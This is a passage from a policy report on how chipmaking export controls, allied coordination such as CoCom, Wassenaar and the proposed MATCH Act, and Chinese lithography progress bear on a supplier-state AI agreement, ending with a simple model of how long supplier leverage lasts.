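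That stock of TSMC dies is running out, so Huawei must rely increasingly on SMIC to reach its target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. Some accelerators also fail after their dies have passed inspection. Industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75 percent of Ascend 910Cs survived packaging, according to a copy of its analysis on the forum SemiWiki. If that rate still holds, 1.6 million dies would make 600,000 working accelerators, not 800,000.

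Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made on older lithography machines at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times. A simple model shows what this implies about the process. If fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, then:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the die's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. For dies of the same size, a 40 percent yield implies about four times as many defects as an 80 percent yield.

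The formula also shows why a process can work for phone chips but not for AI chips. If 70 percent of dies of 100 square millimetres work, only 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent, of dies six times as large will. The usable share is somewhat higher than this, because designers can recover some faulty AI chips by switching off the damaged cores. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest process, and judged the process good enough for production, but expects yields to be too low for data-centre chips (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026).

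Costs also rise as SMIC tries to print finer features. Lithography expert Chris Mack says in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Tom's Hardware) that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more. Designers can reduce errors by leaving more space between features, but that makes each die larger, so fewer dies fit on a wafer. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools.

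Low yields do not explain why China makes so few AI chips. Huawei's target for the whole year is 1.6 million dies, which would take about 67,000 wafers if each holds about 60 large dies and 40 percent of them work. CSIS's sources said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough immersion lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month on processes of 14 nanometres and finer, so Huawei's target would use less than one month of that capacity. Phone processors and other chips take some of the rest, and a shortage of other tools probably keeps SMIC from using its full lithography capacity.

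Memory is a tighter limit. A 910C carries eight stacks of HBM, so 800,000 of them need 6.4 million stacks. China still depends on imported HBM, and since December 2024 Huawei has had to rely on older stockpiles, smuggled HBM and whatever Chinese firms can make. Chinese HBM output is hard to estimate, but no Chinese firm is yet among the main sellers.

### Chinese chipmaking tools

Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under 10% in 2021 to over 25% in 2026. Most of this growth has been outside lithography. Two researchers quoted in CSET's *China lags in chip lithography, influential DC think tank says* still call lithography "the critical chokepoint".

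In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that China had started making immersion machines too, at a state-backed company in Shanghai. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). By comparison, ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025.

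Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which the state set up in August 2023 with about $1 billion. The name comes from a single anonymous source, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The production figures also come from press reports, and nobody has published independent measurements of the machines' speed or overlay. SMIC has been testing an earlier Chinese immersion machine since September 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres report that its makers designed it for 28-nanometre chips and that SMIC is trying to use it for 7-nanometre ones.

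Japan still supplies some critical parts of the new machines, so it could slow production by withholding them, at least until Chinese firms learn to make their own.

China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage. Engineers completed a prototype in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by TrendForce (2026). The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not yet produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The machine must also print accurately on thousands of wafers without breaking down.

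Estimates of when China will have a usable EUV machine differ by a decade or more. A Chinese government roadmap set a target of domestic EUV machines before 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive has spoken of China having advanced chipmaking tools in general in three to four years, but he wants to sell chips to China and benefits if people think controls are futile. In AI Futures Project's baseline forecast, which draws on ASML's history, China produces immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s.

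An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* implies an even later date. ASML's customers did not sell devices with EUV-made chips until 2019, so at the same pace China would need about 15 years. It could go faster because its engineers know the design works and some used to work for ASML. But China has to develop many parts itself that ASML could buy from any supplier.

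CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* criticizes forecasts of this kind for assuming that China must repeat the step from DUV to EUV, and predicts that China will look for ways around the bottleneck instead. A new method could make the EUV forecast irrelevant, but it would also need years of work before a fab could use it.

### How much the installed machines could produce

*DUV Immersion Lithography*, which the think tank CTS published on 26 September 2026, gives the most detailed estimate of China's potential output. It estimates how many AI chips China could make if lithography were the only limit. According to Lianhe Zaobao, it was written by Nicholas Brown, a former American export-control official, and Saif Khan, a former White House and Commerce Department adviser.

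The inputs include the number of machines of each model, what each can process, the share of their time that goes to AI chips, and future imports. In outline, the calculation is:

accelerators a year = machines × share of time spent on AI chips × accelerators per machine

China has about 270 NXT:1980i machines. If each can support production of 100,000 Ascend 910Cs a year, together they could support 27 million a year by making nothing else. If they spent a tenth of their time on AI chips, they could support 2.7 million, more than three times Huawei's target for 2026.

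The results depend heavily on the scenario:

| Scenario | Chinese AI chip output compared with American output | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Production in early 2026 | 1 to 2 percent | Fedasiuk and Torres |
| No more imports, and installed machines make only AI chips, through 2035 | About 10 percent | ChinaTalk, from Brown |
| Exports of tools to China stop now; output in the mid-2030s | About 1 percent | ChinaTalk, from the CTS report |
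| Imports continue at the 2024–25 rate for ten years, China prioritises AI and American growth slows | Near parity is possible | ChinaTalk, from Brown |

The 1 percent projection appears in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, an interview with Khan. It is a tenth of Brown's ceiling, presumably because it is based on most of China's machines making chips for phones, cars and other products.

Brown attributes the 10 percent ceiling to physics and machine speed, but it also depends on how much the United States produces. 27 million 910Cs a year would be a tenth of American output only if the United States made the equivalent of 270 million a year. Even allowing for the 910C's lower performance, that is several times Zakaria's figure for all the computing the United States now has. China's maximum would be somewhat lower than 27 million if the same machines also had to make the HBM. Still,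 if a shortage of electricity or money stopped American output from growing, China could in principle produce much more than a tenth of it with its existing machines.

Brown's ceiling also assumes that the number and speed of the machines stay roughly fixed. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that Chinese fabs are upgrading their machines to make them faster and more accurate. Machines of this class print 275 to 330 wafers an hour, so upgrading the slowest to match the fastest would raise their output by 20 percent. China could also buy machines second-hand, and one version of the NXT:1980i is readily available that way, according to Tom's Hardware. The total would fall if machines wore out without ASML's servicing.

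Domestic machines could raise the ceiling more. Brown is confident that China will not make good enough immersion machines in large numbers until some time in the 2030s. If Aishengna instead reached its target of 20 a year in 2027 and kept up that rate, it would have made 185 by the end of 2035. That is more than half the 343 that Chinese fabs have imported since 2012. If all 185 worked as well as ASML's, which is doubtful, the ceiling would rise from 10 percent to about 15 percent.

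Continued imports would make a larger difference. China has roughly 300 immersion machines suited to advanced chips. Importing another 90 a year would bring the total to 1,200 in ten years and raise the ceiling proportionally, to about 40 percent of American output. Even then, near parity would require American production to grow much more slowly than the model's ceiling assumes. Imports may already be slowing. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) reports that China imported 7 percent less chipmaking equipment in April 2026 than a year earlier, though a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

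The least certain assumption is that China masters all the chipmaking tools other than lithography. Until it does, stopping lithography sales would have little effect on its AI chip output.

### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

China was already trying to build its own lithography machines before it faced export controls, though critics argue that the controls drive it to build what it can no longer buy. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces the priority China gives to lithography to a national science plan that began in 2006. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists the targets in the roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial programme announced in 2015. Chinese firms were to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020, make immersion machines before 2025, and make EUV machines before 2030.

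China's spending on its chip industry was also rising before the 2022 controls. Its first national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its second raised about 204 billion in 2019. A third raised 344 billion in 2024 and, according to CSIS, prioritized chipmaking equipment after the United States tightened its controls. The clearest effect of the controls was therefore probably on where the money went.

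The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers customers. A fab that could buy from ASML or Applied Materials had little reason to risk its production on an untested local machine. SMIC could no longer buy from them for some of its lines, and other fabs had to expect the same restrictions. As fabs began using local machines, the toolmakers could learn from problems that appear only in a working fab. The controls probably explain much of the rise in these toolmakers' market share since 2021, though they had state support and would have gained some sales anyway.

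Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argues that the controls ultimately weaken American technology leadership by encouraging China to develop its own equipment and buy more from third countries. McGuire (2025), by contrast, told Congress that the controls have slowed China's advanced chipmaking and that their main fault is the gaps that remain. He considers chipmaking equipment uniquely hard for China to replace.

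Both views can be partly right, since the controls give Chinese firms more reason to build tools while making it harder for Chinese fabs to produce chips. Progress on different types of tool suggests that how hard a tool is to build has mattered more than how much China needs to replace it. China has had the strongest reason to replace EUV machines, which it has never been able to buy, but has made the least progress on them. It has gained most in etching and deposition, where several foreign firms had already succeeded. In 2019 CSET predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, and five machines a year do not yet contradict that.

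Another argument against controls is that sales to China pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. China accounted for 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and for a larger share of revenue at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Losing those sales could shrink research budgets just as Chinese rivals were gaining customers.

Other buyers are now making up for much of the lost Chinese business. ASML has reported record earnings and plans to expand production, although China's share of its sales has fallen sharply since 2024. The argument would be stronger in a slump, when toolmakers would have idle capacity and fewer other buyers. Governments could also pay for some of the research, which would cost little compared with what they hope to gain from the controls.

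Hindustan Times argues that a wider ban on DUV sales would harm Western firms while doing little to slow China's push for self-sufficiency. The same article says that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. These claims are consistent only if they concern different periods. A ban would restrict output as soon as fabs needed more machines, while the results of any faster progress in Chinese toolmaking would come years later. If the forecasts for the 2030s are right, the suppliers would gain several years of lower Chinese output before facing a stronger competitor.

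The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the critics' claim. Controls probably sped up Chinese toolmaking, but they did not start it. Ending them now would be unlikely to stop it, because a government that has once lost access to foreign machines would want its own even if suppliers offered to sell again.

### States without China's scale

Even a large country needs decades to build an advanced chip industry. China's SMIC was founded in 2000 and sold its first 7-nanometre chips in 2022, using imported tools throughout. A smaller state cut off at the start would also have to develop its own tools, with far fewer engineers and a home market too small to cover the cost.

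Russia's experience shows how difficult domestic chip production is for a state cut off from supply. TSMC and most Western suppliers stopped selling to Russia in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine, and its fabs mostly make chips at 90 nanometres and above, using older imported equipment. The Russian developer ZNTC has completed the country's first lithography machine that can print 130-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware expects fabs to use it for production late this decade or early in the next. Leading chipmakers used 130-nanometre processes in about 2001, so Russia's domestic lithography would then be nearly 30 years behind.

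A 130-nanometre process fits less than a hundredth as many transistors into the same area as the process Nvidia used for the H100. Russia could make a simple AI processor this way, but would need thousands of large chips to match a few dozen H100s. Buying Chinese accelerators or smuggling in Nvidia's would be much easier, so cutting Russia off would depend almost entirely on what China did.

**The Gulf states** have money and energy but no advanced fabs. Abu Dhabi tried to buy its way into the industry in 2009, when its state investors formed GlobalFoundries from the factories of the American chip designer AMD. They put billions of dollars into the company, which had experienced staff and full access to foreign tools, but in 2018 it gave up developing a 7-nanometre process because of the cost. Its fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, so Abu Dhabi could not count on them in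 a dispute with the supplier states.

A Gulf government willing to accept losses could continue where a commercial firm stopped. It could pay foreign engineers to build a domestic fab, but it would still need a foreign supplier for the chipmaking machines. Without them, it would start from almost nothing and would probably need decades to make a useful AI chip.

**India** is further along, and the supplier states are helping it. The Tata plant in Gujarat will use technology from Powerchip of Taiwan, and the plant's most advanced process will be 28 nanometres. TSMC took about seven years to go from 28 nanometres to 7. If Tata began production in 2027 and matched that pace, it would reach 7 nanometres in 2034, still using imported machines. India has many experienced chip designers but no lithography industry. It too is probably decades away from making an advanced AI chip entirely with its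 own tools.

Under an allied agreement, China might eventually sell its own chipmaking machines to states cut off from supply. Its first machines are going to Chinese fabs, which will probably take most of the output for years. China could export finished accelerators sooner, though Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. Under a joint agreement, China would withhold both the machines and the accelerators.

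These long delays apply to advanced chips, but a state could reach a low training ceiling such as MIRI's with older ones. Nvidia's M40, a 28-nanometre processor from 2015, performs about 7 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, about 9,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Making that many would take 200 wafers, at 45 working chips per wafer, and Tata plans to process 50,000 wafers a month. The M40 also uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

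India would first have to design such a chip. Connecting 9,000 slow processors would waste much of their capacity, so India would need more, perhaps several times as many. Even then the fab could make them in a day or two. Once the plant was running, suppliers could not prevent this by refusing to sell lithography machines. They would have to inspect what the plant made, or threaten to withhold the parts, materials and servicing it needs for all its other chips.

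## Keeping the supplier states together

Refusing to sell works only if every other supplier that could fill the order also refuses. But each supplier state has a reason to sell, because its firms could win the whole order while the others abstain. The United States and its allies faced this problem in their Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. They face it again over chipmaking equipment for China, on which the US and Dutch governments now openly disagree.

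### When one defection is enough

Suppose a government values the profit from a sale at 3, and the harm to its security if the buyer gets the goods at 5. If every other supplier is refusing, selling would leave it 2 worse off, so it refuses too. If another state is already selling, the harm will happen anyway, and by refusing it would only lose the profit. Governments like this can keep refusing as long as each trusts the others to refuse. A government that puts the harm at only 2 will sell regardless of what the others do, unless someone compensates or threatens it.

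European governments probably see less harm in selling to China than Washington does. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) relays an argument from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, that Europe's main security problem is Russia.

The danger also depends on whether suppliers compete or need each other. If three states each make a complete product, all three must refuse to sell it for the controls to work. If each refuses with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or 51 percent. If the product instead needs a part from each state, one refusal is enough to block it, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.2³, or 99 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence each other.

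An EUV lithography machine needs parts from several states, and some of them could block production alone. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands with German optics and a light source built in San Diego. The United States could withhold the light source, but Germany would find it harder to withhold the optics because goods move freely within the European Union. Controlling etching tools depends more on cooperation between states, since both American and Japanese firms sell them.

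### CoCom

The closest precedent for an allied agreement on chips is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies founded it in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc, and soon extended its controls to China. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members agreed on lists of goods to control, and each enforced the controls under its own law, without a treaty.

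A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the committee for an exception. Any other member could veto the exception, so the ban stayed in place when members disagreed. Nuclear suppliers cannot veto each other's exports.

The veto did not end commercial rivalry. CoCom at first restricted more goods for China than for the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain, which wanted the trade, announced that it would drop the extra restrictions, and other members followed. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline by extending its controls to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to firms using American technology under licence. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and the United States lifted the sanctions after five months.

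CoCom's best-known failure came from firms deceiving their own governments. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union about $17 million worth of milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The exporters described the machines as simpler models that CoCom did not restrict, and Japanese officials approved the sale. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal informed CoCom in 1985, but Japan's first inquiry found nothing. Japan brought charges only in 1987, after American pressure.

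Japan fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and two executives received suspended sentences. The US Congress went further and banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter, though the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived. Japan then strengthened its export law. The case suggests that weak licensing in one member state can undermine a common control list, and that members may need a way to punish each other's firms.

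CoCom lasted 45 years, partly because its members shared an adversary and most of them depended on American protection. They dissolved it in March 1994, when they wanted to trade with and support the new Russian government.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Its members agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods, but each decides its own exports and none can veto another's sale.

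CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* gives several reasons why the Wassenaar Arrangement has not worked for controlling chips. Every member must agree before an item is added to the control list. Members usually consider additions only once a year, and the process can take up to three years even when all goes well. Russia, as a member, can block any addition with geopolitical consequences. The founding document also says that the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states, which rules out a control aimed at China.

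Requiring every member's consent had different effects in CoCom and Wassenaar. CoCom needed it to add an item to its list, but once the item was listed, any member could block an exception to the ban. In Wassenaar, any member can keep a new item off the list, and there is no common ban. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by listing all AI chips and chipmaking equipment from the start and requiring every member's consent for exceptions.

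Some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have begun to work around Russia through an informal effort known as "Wassenaar minus one". Like-minded governments adopt matching controls, each under its own law, on items that the arrangement doesn't list.

### What allied law allows

In an early 2025 study, CSIS found that allied governments can generally restrict chips and chipmaking equipment by adding them to a national control list. But none has a real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, and few can easily blacklist a particular company.

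| State | What its law allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | National controls on unlisted goods for public security, under Article 9 of the EU's export regulation; it used this in June 2023 for chipmaking equipment | No company blacklist outside sanctions law |
| Germany | National controls under the same article | The same limit |
| Japan | National controls under a 1949 trade law; it used this in 2023 for 23 types of equipment | Its blacklist covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
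| South Korea | National controls; a separate law lets it stop firms from transferring sensitive technology to China | Narrower powers over particular buyers than the United States has |
| Taiwan | National controls, some of which apply to all of China; other rules restrict work for China's chip industry | Narrower powers over particular buyers than the United States has |

Taiwan has since gone further, adding Huawei and SMIC to its own export blacklist in June 2025.

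Companies can evade export controls that apply only within a country's borders. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan's rules did not apply there.

The informal 2023 deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had similar gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told Congress that the deal would not restrict supplies to China's own toolmakers. Reuters reported that Japan would not refuse licences by default.

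CSIS concludes that the allies lag behind Washington partly because they lack legal powers, but also because of their willingness to act and their enforcement. The Dutch and Japanese governments used existing laws, but still took four to six months to enforce the controls they announced in March 2023. China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. An AI agreement could require each member to pass any export control laws it lacks before the agreement took effect, and to freeze sales in the meantime.

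### The MATCH Act

Members of the US Congress from both parties want to force the allies to catch up. In April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. Servicing is the largest gap. American toolmakers may not service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

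The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out a sequence:

1. Within 60 days of the act becoming law, American officials list the equipment and fabs it covers.
2. American diplomats ask the supplier states to ban sales of this equipment to all of China, and to ban the sale or servicing of any relevant item at the listed fabs.
3. After 150 days, officials certify either that each ally has complied, or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
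4. If an ally has not complied, the Commerce Department imposes the controls itself, on the machines or on essential parts for them.
5. Washington can lift these controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones, and must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own.

The bill covers foreign machines with any American content, or with a chip presumed to be made with American tools or software. CSIS observes that a similar American rule from December 2024 effectively treats every chip on earth as American. Such a test would cover nearly every modern lithography machine.

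The equipment list includes every immersion DUV machine, as well as tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM. Under the bill, other equipment qualifies unless China can make enough of it to meet 75 percent of demand from the restricted countries, and make it well enough that an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be at least as willing to buy the Chinese tool. An AI agreement could use a similar test to drop controls that no longer constrain anyone.

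The covered fabs are Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, along with every facility of Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Chinese toolmakers. Affiliates and joint ventures are also covered, so a company could not avoid the restrictions by moving a production line to a subsidiary. The countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's.

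A House committee considered a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill as introduced | House committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Companies covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required; a reporting clause implies a presumption of refusal |
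| Expiry | None | After five years |

The committee approved an amended substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April (BillTrack50). By then the sponsors had dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* in Tom's Hardware.

Any such deadline gives China time to stockpile. If Chinese fabs kept buying 90 immersion machines a year, the estimated rate in 2024 and 2025, they would import another 37 in 150 days, or 74 under the longest deadline in the House text. Both versions require officials to take steps against stockpiling before they grant an extension, but neither stops sales while diplomats negotiate.

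Dutch ministers lobbied against the bill in Washington for months. In November 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). Germany also objected. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, warned that selective American enforcement could erode European trust (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The Dutch government prefers to decide licences case by case and coordinate controls voluntarily.

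It has a commercial reason too. ASML's finance chief said that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent. China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. The ban would therefore eliminate most of ASML's remaining Chinese business, perhaps because the bill counts installing a machine as servicing.

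The Dutch campaign seems to have won only a partial concession. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, but would no longer face an outright ban. Congress had not yet published or voted on the final text. How much the concession helps toolmakers will depend on how often officials grant permission.

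The act would deal with the trust problem by penalizing defection, but it would also show the allies that Washington can overrule them on goods they make themselves. In 1982, the Europeans could order their firms to deliver despite American objections. This time their governments might comply, because ASML can't easily replace its American parts, but they might also put less effort into catching smugglers or sharing intelligence.

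### American chip sales to China

Washington has weakened its case with other supplier states by letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China. It required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in August to approve sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. China discouraged its companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Those chips must pass through the United States for testing, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them there.

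Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That would be about 77,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by MIRI's 2025 figure for H100s, but Nvidia has not published a count. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong and still needed Beijing's permission to enter.

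At the same price, those 600,000 chips would be worth about $19 billion, so Nvidia can't have recorded most of them as sales that quarter. If they had all entered China, they would have added nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. The Chinese government, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips, therefore did more to limit these sales than the US government did.

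On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders also agreed to put in the defence bill, would ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

Groothuis says the United States applies a double standard by selling chips to China while blocking European machines. American officials could answer, as MIRI does, that machines need stricter treatment than chips. That argument is reasonable but hard to make to a country that would bear most of the cost. The tariff also gives the American government a financial interest in approving sales. An agreement would be more stable if suppliers shared the cost of refusing sales, for example by compensating the toolmakers that lost most.

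### China's counter-measures

China has responded to export controls by restricting materials that the supplier states need. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rules on lithography machines, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium starting in August. On 3 December 2024, a day after new American chip controls, it banned exports of both metals to the United States.

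Prices outside China rose steeply, but American chip production continued. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on both metals would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, about 0.01 percent of GDP. Chipmakers also need so little gallium that members of an agreement could stockpile several years' supply at modest cost.

Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets containing them. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. In October China announced controls on foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, imitating the American rule on foreign products. Exports for making advanced chips would have needed individual approval.

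After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, China suspended the October measures for a year and temporarily lifted its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States. In return, the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. This is the clearest evidence that China can make a supplier state withdraw an export control, although tariffs were also part of the deal.

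The Netherlands had a similar experience that autumn. Its government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its control order in November. Fear of another shortage may partly explain Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act.

China threatened further, unspecified counter-measures after the American rule on rented computing in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Under an allied agreement, China could do the most damage by singling out one supplier state. The others would need to promise in advance to share their stocks with that state, or it might give in alone.

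### Pax Silica and its rival

The United States has also tried to build a voluntary coalition. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI models and minerals. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* lists Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union among those that joined in 2026.

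Governments evidently find it much easier to endorse common principles than to give up sales. On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco: the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. They called the protection of AI supply chains a shared endeavour and proposed five working groups (Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The American official in charge expected the Netherlands and Germany to sign the following week. Ten days after the San Francisco meeting, Berendsen was campaigning against the MATCH Act, although the Netherlands is also a member.

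In July 2026 Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes Chinese open-weight AI models (models anyone can download and run). In a draft letter described in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the US State Department would tell 35 countries that they cannot belong to both coalitions and urge them to "choose deliberately". Reuters could not establish when Washington planned to send the letter or whether it might change the text first.

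Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both the American coalition and the Chinese organisation. It has minerals that each side wants, so it can bargain with both, as India did with its nuclear suppliers in the 1950s. One case from the Chinese organisation's first weeks is weak evidence of how many others would do the same. Qatar and the Emirates joined the American coalition, probably in part because they want Nvidia's chips. They could shift their loyalty if China offered comparable chips with fewer conditions.

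Forcing countries to choose could also weaken an AI agreement, because a government that chose China's coalition would have less reason to help stop diversion, and smugglers could use its territory. The suppliers might do better to let countries join both coalitions and base access to chips only on how well a country controls them.

### If China joins

A joint agreement would remove the main cause of the present disputes. ASML could keep some of its Chinese business, with any consent the agreement required, and the markets closed to members' firms would be much smaller. China would have no reason to punish the Netherlands for refusing to sell to a third state. China could also withhold gallium and rare earths from outsiders, making it harder for them to start a chip industry.

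However, if China joined the group, Washington could not easily coerce it, so the other members would have to rely on Beijing to police Chinese firms. China also makes nearly everything an AI chip needs, though much of it is inferior or depends on imported machines. A Chinese official who broke the agreement could therefore offer outsiders a working data centre, while a Dutch official could offer them a chipmaking machine.

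If adding a new chip to the control list required unanimity, China or the United States could stall the addition, as Russia does in the Wassenaar Arrangement. To avoid this, the members could agree at the outset on a formula, such as a limit on total processing performance, so that any new chip above the limit would be controlled automatically.

### If a large supplier leaves

The consequences of an exit would depend on what the departing state could supply alone.

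| State that leaves | What outsiders could gain | What the other members could do |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV and immersion machines | Withhold American light sources and other parts |
| South Korea | HBM from firms with 83 percent of the market | Withhold chipmaking tools, parts and servicing |
| Taiwan | Advanced foundry services | Withhold lithography machines, parts and design software |
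| United States | Nvidia's designs, design software and many chipmaking tools | Refuse to make or package the chips, or to supply memory |
| China, under a joint agreement | Complete but weaker AI chips, and materials | Withhold machines, parts and servicing |

Most of these measures would take months to hurt the departing state, because it would have stocks of parts and finished goods. They would also work only if the remaining members stayed united after the first defection. Where other firms could supply the same goods, each government would see customers switch to rival suppliers, and its own refusal would achieve less. An agreement could require members to maintain their controls for a fixed period after any state leaves, which would give them time to bring that state back.

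An allied agreement would probably end if the United States left. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory still stop Nvidia from producing chips, but all three rely on American military protection and would be unlikely to try.

If China left a joint agreement, even very small exports of its chips would do immediate harm. Huawei aims to make about 800,000 accelerators in 2026. One percent of that is 8,000, and if each were half as fast as an H100, they would equal 4,000 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, a non-party state that bought them could pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and reach 10²⁶ in less than ten months.

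## How long supplier leverage lasts

Even if every supplier refuses to sell, a non-party state can smuggle some chips and perhaps make others, while better algorithms reduce the number it needs. Suppliers keep their leverage only until the state has enough chips to do what the suppliers want to prevent. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long that takes.

### The model

Let *S* be the number of working chips the state has, in H100-equivalents. Each year it smuggles in *m* chips, makes *d* chips and loses a fraction *w* of its stock to wear:

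*S* next year = (1 − *w*) × *S* this year + *m* + *d*

Let *R* be the number of chips it needs to train a model of a given capability. If better algorithms divide the computing needed by *g* each year, then after *t* years:

*R* = *R* today ÷ *g*ᵗ

The leverage ends when *S* reaches *R*.

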